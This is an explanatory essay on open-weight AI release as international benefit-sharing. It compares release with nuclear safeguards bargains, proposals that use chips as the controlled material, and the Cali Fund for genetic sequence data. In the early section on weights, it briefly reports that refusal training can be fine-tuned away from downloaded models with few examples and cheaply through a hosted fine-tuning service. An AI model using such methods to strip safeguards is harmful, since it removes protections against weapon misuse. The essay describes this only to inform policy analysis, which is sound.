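# Open-weight AI release as a form of international benefit-sharing

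## What is being shared, and the two claims in dispute

Open-weight release means publishing a trained AI model so that anyone can download it, run it and alter it. Some governments, companies and scholars see it as a way of sharing AI with countries that cannot afford to build such models themselves. The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, put open-source AI forward as a vehicle for inclusive development across the Global South. (Open-source AI, strictly speaking, is more than a download: it also comes with freer terms of use and information about data and code.)

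Both sides start from the fact that nobody can take back a published model. Supporters hold that publication is the fairest form of sharing because recipients do not have to negotiate with a supplier or trust one. Critics hold that it gives away technology that could have been traded for safety commitments, and that it removes conditions that a negotiated agreement might have attached.

### Weights, downloads and hosted access

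A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, reads off a likely next word, and repeats. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but finding the right weights is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

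Most people use AI models through hosted access, without ever handling the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a programming interface), and the model runs on its owner's servers and returns only the answer. The owner can therefore log requests, refuse dangerous ones, change the price, fix a flaw for every user at once, and shut out a person or a whole country. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that hosting may also expose prompts and answers to the provider and exclude people through price or eligibility rules.

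A hospital or ministry that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without the owner's involvement, even offline, so no patient file or state paper has to leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. Some owners let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights. Some developers who release weights also publish the training data and code.

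A developer's safeguards are easy to remove once the weights are released. A model refuses a request for help with a weapon either because its developer trained it to refuse or because a separate filter on the server caught the request. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the filter and train the refusal away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this training takes only a few dozen examples and a few minutes. It also cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But a company that discovers such an attack on a model it hosts can close the account and change the service, which the publisher of a downloaded model cannot do.

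The publisher also cannot recall the copies, because no register of them exists. A developer can delete its download page, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this stops many casual users. But it does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and nothing forces the holders of those copies to install a corrected version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with over 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. Many of these will be repeat downloads by the same users, but a recall even a few hours after publication would still come too late.

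### What counts as benefit-sharing

Dennis and colleagues define international AI benefit-sharing as any effort to help other countries gain AI's economic or wider social benefits, or gain them sooner. They find three motives behind calls for it.

One motive for sharing AI's benefits is growth. AI could raise productivity and improve health care or schooling in poorer countries, but it may arrive late and at a price few there can pay. In early 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. States at the frontier of AI can use access to win partners and markets, to persuade rivals that losing the AI race would not be a disaster,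 or to reward countries that sign up to safety rules.

These motives conflict, as Dennis and colleagues openly acknowledge. A supplier can use the threat of cutting off access as a tool of foreign policy, but for a country that wanted AI in order to be self-reliant, that threat defeats the purpose.

States or companies could also share the benefits of AI in three ways. They could share the resources that go into it, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They could share access to finished systems, or they could share money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits. Dennis and colleagues put open models under access to systems, next to apps and APIs, chiefly because a free model removes one of the costs of use. This placement is slightly awkward because weights are also a raw material, and a developer who holds them can build a new model on top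 without paying for the original training. An open model is thus closer to a shared resource than a subscription is, which helps to explain its appeal to governments that care about self-determination. Open release only partly suits the geopolitical motive. A country can win friends and users by publishing a model, but it cannot reward good behaviour that way, because everyone else gets the model too.

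Whether release counts as benefit-sharing depends on the definition. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety" and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. Under this definition, publishing a model with dangerous capabilities would not be benefit-sharing, however many people downloaded it. It could be under Dennis and colleagues' wider definition, with the danger weighed against the gain. The wider definition is more useful here because the narrower one settles part of the dispute by definition.

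Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) take a more sceptical view in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They suspect that "sharing" can be a polite word for dependency, and they note that earlier schemes in global health and outer space rarely shifted power towards poorer countries. They mainly object to deals made on terms set by the more powerful side, so supporters of open release can fully agree with them.

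### The claim for release

A compact statement of this side appears in China Economic Net's *Open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance* (2026), an interview in a Chinese state-linked outlet with Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank. A developer in Lagos, São Paulo or Jakarta, the article runs, can download an advanced model and adapt it without negotiating a conventional technology-transfer agreement. Spelled out, the claim rests on four premises:

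1. A recipient pays nothing for the weights.
2. A recipient needs nobody's permission to obtain them.
3. Nobody can later withdraw them.
4. A recipient can adapt the model to local languages, laws and needs.

The first premise holds for the model file but much less for using the model. Running a model takes chips, electricity and often an internet connection, which are scarce in the countries the argument is about. China Economic Net itself cites World Bank figures showing that lower-middle- and low-income economies held only about 5 per cent of the world's shared commercial data-centre capacity in June 2025. Dennis and colleagues add that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, offers a partial answer. He argues that training is out of reach for most countries, but smaller versions of published models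 run on conventional servers, so downloading them gets around part of the hardware barrier. This answer is weaker for larger models.

Supporters have a strong point about permission, subject to the terms of particular licences. In the foreword to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models, East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on a phone with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium with its own national model. "None of them asked permission", Krikorian writes. The Swiss example fits less well here because the consortium trained its own model rather than receiving one.

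A download differs from a subscription mainly in that nobody can withdraw the weights. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection and so has an interest in the question, describes this as the difference between renting and owning in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Ownership is limited, though, because a downloaded copy stays as good as it was on the day of release while frontier models improve. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level about four months after closed ones. A country that relies on downloads keeps the models it has, but it depends on somebody choosing to publish the next one.

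Finally, adaptation takes people. Lin agrees that each country has to do the work itself, with local talent that can turn the technology into local applications. The premise covers what recipients are permitted to do, not whether they are able to do it.

### The claim against release

The opposing claim has three premises, numbered here from five:

5. Publication gives away something that its owner could have exchanged for commitments.
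6. Published weights carry no conditions that anyone can enforce.
7. Publication exposes states that never chose it.

The fifth premise concerns diplomatic leverage. Dennis and colleagues suggest that frontier states could make access to AI's benefits conditional on joining international safety efforts, much like the "Atoms for Peace" programme, through which the United States promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad. A state that can download a comparable model for free has less reason to join. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization has the same problem. Its main offer to members is access to models, which China has already given away, as Cheung and Wang (2026) observe in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

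Two things weaken the premise. First, AI powers have more to trade than weights. An article in Just Security argues that export controls cannot decide who leads in AI once open models spread the technology worldwide, but that controls on chip-making equipment still preserve leverage. Second, a bargain is only worth something if each side expects the other to keep it. Dennis and colleagues think that potential recipients would doubt the promises of frontier states. There are grounds for such doubt, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country which plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. A modest model that a country can already run locally may therefore be worth more to it than a better one it has only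 been promised.

The sixth premise is harder to dispute. A publisher can attach a licence, which may bind a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but it will not bind a criminal, and nobody can see who is breaking it. The OECD's guide *AI openness* says that once weights are released, control over how people use them is "effectively lost".

The seventh premise concerns people who neither release nor download the model. Cyberattacks and biological weapons cross borders, and Dennis and colleagues expect that such harms could fall hardest on low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer means to prevent or repair them. A government that would have preferred the weights to stay private cannot opt out of these risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a developer should not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely. Gomes accepts that the equalising potential of open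 weights is inseparable from their risks, but replies that restriction moves risk around more than it removes it, because users shut out of legitimate channels turn to smuggled chips, informal tools and unsupervised providers.

### Which premises are about facts and which about fairness

The first four premises and the sixth are factual. The fifth is also factual but harder to verify, because it depends on whether one party would have offered a bargain, another would have accepted it, and both would have kept to it. No one can observe any of this after the weights are released. The seventh combines a factual question, how much danger publication adds, with a normative one, whether anyone may impose that danger on a country without asking.

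Both sides need a principle as well as the facts to reach their conclusions. Supporters who argue that open release is the fairest way to share because nobody can withdraw it must also believe that a share the holder controls is better than a larger one that lasts only as long as the supplier wishes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states another principle supporters can use, that everyone should share in the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. It also remarks that many international agreements look more like deals than acts of justice. Critics need a principle too, roughly that no state should carry a risk it had no say in. This is attractive, but it applies more widely than they may want, because poorer countries had no say in the building of closed frontier models either.

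Commey's paper is helpful in keeping the two kinds of question apart. It models a laboratory that must decide whether to publish a model useful for both attack and defence. Suppose a group that is denied the model finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, through theft, a rival's release or its own work. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and its chance of still having nothing after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to that group, publishing it today raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by

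*q* × e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline uses illustrative, not measured, rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders. Without publication, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still be waiting for access after one year, so publication adds more to the defenders if the model is equally useful to both. Withholding delays only those who have no other means of access. By the same formula, publication gives petty criminals nearly the whole of *q*, because they have almost no other means of access and their λ is therefore near zero.

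The model does not include recipient states, but it extends naturally to them. A poor country's hospitals and small cyber-defence team would be in the slow group, and so would its local fraudsters. How fast each group would find a substitute is a hard empirical question. Commey also has to assume how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against gains for very many people, which is not an empirical question. Each of the paper's four policies, which range from hosted access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some set of inputs.

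Nine cases test the premises, most of them by showing what happened when somebody had to act on one. Two are older than the current dispute. The nuclear bargain, in which states accepted inspections in return for civilian technology, is the main precedent for exchanging access for commitments. The dispute over genetic sequence data is about whether giving free access to something valuable shares its benefits or avoids sharing them. China's open models and its World AI Cooperation Organization test how much a giver really gives away. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, bears on the value of access that nobody can withdraw. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, tests adaptation, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that takes a great deal of computing power to run, tests the premise that a download costs nothing. The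 licences of the Llama and Kimi models bear on two premises, since a binding term would count against both "no permission needed" and "no enforceable conditions". The rise in AI-assisted attacks tests the premises for states that never chose release. China's tiered proposals, under which developers would publish ordinary models and hold back the most dangerous, test whether a country has to choose between giving and bargaining.

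## The nuclear bargain and proposals to copy it for AI

The nuclear bargain dates to December 1953, when President Eisenhower used his "Atoms for Peace" speech to offer other countries help in using atomic energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and turned a loose American offer into obligations that now bind 191 parties. Several authors have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, mostly with advanced chips in place of uranium. They face a difficulty that the nuclear negotiators did not, because an open-weight model, unlike a reactor, can be downloaded.

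### What the treaty exchanges

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. Article III sets out how outsiders can check that the other parties keep their promise, and Article IV sets out what those parties receive in return.

Under Article III, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, keep accounts of its nuclear material and let inspectors check them. The safeguards cover all the material in the country's peaceful programme, wherever it came from. The article also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material.

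The first part of Article IV protects an "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they keep their promises about weapons. The second part is weaker. It commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information, and asks those that can help to do so with the needs of developing areas in mind. It sets no quantity, price or date, and does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor to a particular country. A state that published its AI models could argue that it had already met a duty this loose. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, concedes that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's sharing programmes have fallen short of their aspirations.

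The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and polices it. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who wants a similar agency for AI, stresses this double role in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and notes that the policing grew slowly. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, some thirteen years after the agency's founding. The agency now monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on its precedents.

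The NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low, as Scher and colleagues note, but four states have built weapons in addition to the five the treaty recognizes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew before testing its first bomb in 2006.

### What weak conditions cost: the CIRUS reactor

India made its first nuclear bomb with plutonium from a donated research reactor. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, later called CIRUS, to be built at Trombay near Bombay. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows down neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. A reactor of this type turns part of its uranium into plutonium, and India built a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

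India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. Neither country had secured inspections or an agreed definition of "peaceful". On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had spent years studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, and Article V of the NPT provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use, but by then the reactor had been running for a decade. India had refused to sign the NPT, so the test did not breach the treaty.

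Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor. India could make the fuel itself and ran the reactor until 2010. Canada's leverage lay in what India had yet to receive, so the break did more damage to a power reactor in Rajasthan, which was still under construction with Canadian help and opened years late.

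The suppliers then tightened their terms. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975, as a group now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to give an explicit assurance that they would not use supplies for any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it, and had to accept safeguards and limits on passing the goods on. But a buyer could still accept inspection of an imported reactor while running a separate, uninspected programme, whether secret or not. American law closed this gap for American exports in 1978 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which shows that suppliers can also loosen their conditions for countries they want closer ties with.

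A licence that forbids harmful use of published weights gives the publisher roughly the assurance Canada had in 1956, when India promised to use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes. The publisher is worse placed in one respect, because it can't know where all the copies of the weights are, whereas Canada knew where the reactor was.

### Chips in place of uranium

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states that accept its rules. Members would regulate the development of the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits, and cooperate to keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Poorer members could receive subsidised use of advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local staff and institutions, or cash, and they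 would help to decide which options are offered. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

Belfield borrows more directly from Article III. An international agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and check compliance, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar its members from exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that failed the check. To pass, a country would need its own rules on matters such as risk assessments before very large training runs, the security of model weights and audits of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology it oversees, including by helping countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

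The case for using chips as the controlled material is that few companies make them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three for many steps in the AI chip supply chain. The best chips also go out of date within a few years at most, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Chip suppliers therefore have a product that buyers must keep coming back for, which Canada lacked with CIRUS.

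Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have a different purpose. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do so safely, and their draft has the United States and China leading the coalition together. What it offers members is mostly permission. They could go on using existing AI and buying chips, with a presumption that sales between members are approved and sales to non-members refused. The obligations are much heavier than in the other proposals:

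- No member could train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, which is less than some models of 2025 already used.
- Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored site.
- Members would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

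Unlike the NPT, the draft applies the same ceilings to the leading powers as to everyone else, although it initially reserves the governing council for the United States and China.

This draft also addresses the CIRUS problem. A country could join, build a chip industry with imported equipment and then leave, so the draft requires the council's unanimous consent for transfers of chip-making machines, even between members. It also makes leaving harder than the NPT does, requiring twelve months' notice instead of three. During that time, the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

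The Oxford framework of December 2025, from Adan and colleagues, is less of a trade than the other three. Its three pillars are non-proliferation, redistribution of AI's economic gains, and technology transfer with capacity-building. Recipients would have to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and be ready to use what they receive. The readiness requirement is sensible, since a government with no engineers gains little from a data centre, but it could also become a reason to postpone delivery.

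A newer proposal comes from Anthropic, which has a large commercial interest in the outcome. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, reject AI-powered repression, and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries.

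### What happens to published weights

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would have to protect the weights of dangerous models against theft, and export controls could extend to the weights of models known to pose a large risk. The club's rules would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so each member could presumably let its companies publish them. O'Keefe's main worry about sharing is that a recipient could take chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. If weights are published, any state can keep them without ever being bound by the agreement.

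Belfield describes an option between hosting a model and publishing its weights. If several states jointly trained an advanced model, they could give one another access through an API or, if security were good enough, send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would fine-tune the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would check whether licence-holders copied the weights, passed them on or fine-tuned the model in ways that added dangerous abilities.

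The comparison with uranium does not hold for detecting theft, where inspection matters most. Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a store is missing from it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a licence-holder's inventory would still look complete after a theft. Inspectors would have to monitor network connections and staff instead.

Belfield's account also overlooks the possibility that a large company will pay for training and then publish the model. It assumes that rising costs will put the frontier out of reach of open-source groups, so that regulators need to deal with only a handful of very large companies. Costs may well exclude those groups, but Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by roughly four months, which suggests that well-funded developers are publishing models not far behind the frontier.

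Only Scher and colleagues assume that many models' weights have already been published. They count between 50 and 100 models that, by mid-2025, had already used more training than their draft would permit. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. The draft caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations, and exceeding that cap would take enough chips for inspectors to find them.

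A rough calculation suggests that the cap would burden some public-interest adaptation of published models without preventing ordinary misuse. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Suppose a ministry wants to teach a published model its national language from 100 billion tokens. With a model of 8 billion weights, this takes about 4.8 × 10^21 operations, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. With a model of 70 billion weights, it takes about 4.2 × 10^22. The draft would allow this, but unless the project was exempt, the ministry would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Stripping a model's refusals takes so little training that it falls far below any threshold in the draft. The cap does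 serve its intended purpose, which is to stop the creation of more capable AI.

The Oxford framework's safety condition would allow only harmless models to be published. Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails independent tests. Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so governments would have to block the release beforehand.

### Conditions that a download cannot carry

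A negotiated transfer of a model can include conditions on who uses it and how. How well those conditions can be enforced depends on where the weights are, and Belfield's licence-holders are an intermediate case.

| Condition | Supplier hosts the model | Known licence-holder has the weights | Anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vetting | Supplier checks customers | Supplier checks the licence-holder, which checks its users | None |
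| Logging | Supplier records requests | Licence-holder records them for inspectors | Each user decides |
| Usage limits | Server enforces them | Licence-holder enforces them | Licence text only |
| Safeguard updates | Reach every user at once | Licence-holder must install them | Optional |
| Incident reporting | Supplier sees many incidents directly | A duty on the licence-holder | Voluntary, unless national law requires it |
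| Inspection | Supplier's own sites | Known sites | No list of sites |
| Withdrawal | Supplier closes the account | Licence-holder must delete its copies, which is hard to prove | Impossible |

Four of these work fully only while the supplier hosts the model: logging that the supplier can trust, limits enforced by a server, updates that users cannot decline, and withdrawal. Toh and Jain (2026) give a similar list of powers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and conclude that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Vetting, incident reporting and inspection do not need hosting, but they do need a known counterpart with something to lose, such as a licence-holder, so they do not work with anonymous downloaders.

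Toh and Jain raise a further problem for inspection, which is that safety tests apply to only one version of a model. Once others can fine-tune the model, merge it with another or connect it to software tools, the test results do not carry over to the new versions, and no mechanism exists for testing those before people use them. An agency could therefore certify a published model as safe without knowing whether later versions are.

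None of this makes hosting obviously better for the recipient, which has reason to fear that the supplier will cut off its access and log its use. A state that accepts these conditions makes a real concession, and a supplier would normally have to offer something in return.

### The bargaining arithmetic

The size of that payment depends on what a state can get without joining. Let *V* be the value to a state of access inside an agreement, *W* the value of the best open model it can obtain outside, and *c* the cost of the obligations. The state gains by joining only if

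*V* − *W* > *c*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a state values the supplier's offer at *V* = 10 and the burden of its obligations at *c* = 3. If the best open model is worth *W* = 4, joining adds 6, which exceeds the burden, so the state joins. If the best open model is worth 8, joining adds only 2, so the state declines. The decision changes at *W* = 7. The release of a better open model, possibly from a third country, can therefore lead the state to decline even though the terms of the agreement haven't changed. To win the state back when *W* = 8, the supplier would have to raise the value of its offer above 11 or reduce the burden of the obligations below 2, which probably means weaker safety rules.

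Supporters of release can accept every step of this argument and reach the opposite conclusion, because *W* is a benefit to the recipient. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as one advantage of open weights that they let communities in developing regions take part in AI development. A state that declines at *W* = 8 gets 8, which is more than the 10 − 3 = 7 it would get by joining at *W* = 4. The loss falls on whoever would have gained from the state's commitments, which may include its neighbours and, if the commitments would have prevented a disaster, the state itself.

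Both *V* and *W* rise as models improve, so the supplier's leverage depends on the gap between them. If open models follow closed ones by about four months, the supplier is in effect offering a four-month lead. A health ministry would probably give up very little for that, while an agency defending a power grid might give up a good deal. The lag also undermines the seemingly safe compromise of offering recipients an older, less dangerous model, because they can already download one like it.

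Obligations burden some states more than others. A country with no plans to train large models loses little under a training cap. If its *c* is 1, it joins even at *W* = 8. A country with a serious AI industry might put *c* at 6, and it would stay out even at *W* = 4, because it would gain exactly 6, which is no more than its *c*. As open models improve, a bargain of this kind therefore tends to keep the members that had least to give up, and these are less important for controlling the development of dangerous new models.

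Trust can enter the formula too. Suppose the supplier keeps its word with probability *p*, and that a state which is let down has still paid for its obligations but can fall back on the open model. The condition becomes

*p* × (*V* − *W*) > *c*.

At *W* = 4, *p* must exceed 3/6, so the state joins if it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to deliver. At *W* = 6, it needs to be more than 75 per cent confident. Good open models therefore make states more demanding about a supplier's reliability. This is a practical problem for all the proposals, because Dennis and colleagues already expect recipients to doubt the promises of the leading AI states.

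A coalition can also penalize states that stay out. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions against reluctant states, and Amodei wants the coalition to make the consequences of remaining outside clear. If the penalties come to 2, the state with an open model worth 8 is left with 6 outside, gains 4 by joining, and joins. But a state that joins for this reason may comply as little as it can. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to Amodei's plan on related grounds. Ryan argues that the NPT and the IAEA included rivals as well as friends, whereas a closed coalition cannot see where many of the risks are and has little claim on the cooperation of states that had no part in writing its rules. Ryan also notes that the developing world appears in Amodei's essay only as a recipient of benefits. The objection is a good one, though the NPT is a mixed example of fairness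 because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

### What stays scarce after weights are public

The other things a country needs stay scarce after a model is released, but the arithmetic so far treats the model as the only thing on offer. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that people will benefit from advanced AI only with greater investment in the infrastructure to run it in different parts of the world, including through financing and technical support.

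Suppose the agreement also offers chips and engineers worth 4 that the state cannot get elsewhere. At *W* = 8, membership is then worth 14, the gain from joining is 6, and the state joins after all. It would join even if the agreement's own model were no better than the free one, because the extra 4 exceeds the cost of 3. On this view, publishing a model removes it as something to bargain with but may make chips more attractive, since they let a country make fuller use of the model it has downloaded.

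The reply holds only while few countries sell the chips and somebody pays for them. Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips, and a second seller that imposed fewer conditions would give recipient states an alternative source of hardware as well. O'Keefe warns that funding has been a persistent problem for arms control regimes and that nothing guarantees states will be more generous this time.

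## Genetic sequence data: an earlier dispute over whether open access is benefit-sharing

The nuclear bargain covered goods that a supplier could withhold. Governments made a similar but looser bargain over plants, animals and microbes, which began to fail once anyone could download the useful genetic data. They then argued for years over whether free access to that data counts as sharing its benefits or is a way to avoid sharing them. Their compromise, which keeps the data free and asks companies that profit from it to pay, had raised $7,085 by late October 2026.

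### How a download got around the Nagoya Protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, recognises that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources. In 2010 its members adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which set out a procedure for exercising those rights. For example, a company that wants a heat-resistant bacterium from a hot spring in Ethiopia must get the government's consent and then negotiate a contract before it can take a sample. The contract might give Ethiopia a fee, a share of later sales or a part in the research.

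Sequencing offers a way round this. Once a scientist has read the bacterium's DNA and posted the result, the company can download the file, order a synthetic copy of the gene it wants and put that into an ordinary laboratory microbe. The Convention calls such files digital sequence information. According to IDDRI, a Paris think tank on sustainable development, users of open databases escape the Nagoya Protocol and pay no compensation because they no longer have to visit the places the organisms come from. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Protocol covered the files, since it was written for physical material.

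Many scientists and several richer states held that open databases were already a form of benefit-sharing. The Protocol gave them some support, since its annex lists access to databases among the non-monetary benefits a contract can provide. They also had a good practical argument. A biologist identifies an unknown gene by comparing it with millions of others from around the world, and if every country of origin could set terms, a single search might require dozens of contracts. When Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines without waiting for a sample.

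That episode also supports the opposing argument. Poorer countries could read the genome as early as anyone, but many waited much longer for vaccines. Low- and middle-income countries argued that they lacked the technology and funds to innovate with sequence data, so unregulated open access would widen inequalities in research, according to One Ocean Hub's *What does the 2022 UN biodiversity summit outcome on digital sequence information mean for the ocean and ocean research*. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, also complains about who controls the data. Institutions in developed countries run most of the big databases, and users can download from them anonymously and develop products without the consent of the countries of origin, John and Chandrashekar (2026) report in *CBD COP17*, introducing an interview with one of the group's researchers.

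The two sides disagreed partly because one was describing who had permission to use the data and the other was describing who had the ability to use it. Both descriptions were accurate. The same distinction applies to open-weight AI models, which people may be allowed to download but unable to run.

### The settlement of 2022 and 2024

A decision under the Convention first mentioned sequence data in 2016, according to Open Access Government's *Biodiversity COP15 A stepping stone towards effective access and benefit sharing* (2023). After six years of reports and expert groups, the members agreed at their fifteenth conference (COP15), in Montreal in December 2022, to set up a multilateral mechanism for sharing benefits from the data, including a global fund.

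The main reason for a common fund was that nobody could make individual contracts work. Völkerrechtsblog's *A multilateral mechanism for digital sequence information*, a legal commentary, calls tracing the data "practically impossible" and notes that the 2022 decision recognises the problem. A product may draw on thousands of sequences from many countries, some used only for comparison. The commentary concludes that access and benefit-sharing must be separated, so that the information stays open and the duty to share benefits applies only to commercial use of what people learn from it.

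The members worked out the details at COP16 in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. The text they adopted, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), acknowledges the "vital role" of open access in research and adds that all users should share the benefits fairly. The members therefore did not treat open access as sufficient benefit-sharing on its own.

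The decision created the Cali Fund and set out who should pay into it:

- Payment is for companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and biotechnology. The list also includes information services related to the data, "including artificial intelligence".
- A company counts as large enough if, averaged over three years, it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.
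- Its indicative contribution is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue.
- Public databases, universities and public research institutes owe no money, and neither does a company in a listed sector that makes no use of the data.

A drug company with a steady revenue of $800 million and a profit of $120 million exceeds the sales and profit thresholds, so its assets do not matter. One per cent of its profit is $1.2 million, and 0.1 per cent of its revenue is $800,000. The decision does not specify who picks the basis. If the company does, it will pay $800,000 and save a third. Revenue is the cheaper basis for companies with profit margins above 10 per cent, and profit is cheaper for those with lower margins. A company that makes a loss could choose profit and pay nothing.

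This calculation uses no information about which sequences went into which drug, so the scheme avoids the tracing problem. But it also creates a grievance, because a company that uses sequence data for one minor product owes as much as a rival whose whole business depends on it.

A company that pays gets a certificate stating that it has met its obligations under the mechanism for that year. At least half of the money should, where appropriate, support Indigenous peoples and local communities. The rest is mainly for conservation, research and skills in developing countries.

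The passage on payment uses "should" almost throughout. The decision invites governments to encourage companies to contribute but does not require them to. In Scoop's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*, the campaigner Catalina Gonda accuses rich nations of blocking mandatory contributions while promoting private finance as the answer to the funding gap.

### What companies have paid

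The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 at a resumed session of the conference in Rome. In August, Dwyer (2025) reported in *Revealed* that it was still empty. The first payment, of $1,000, came in November, and a British government press release called it a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

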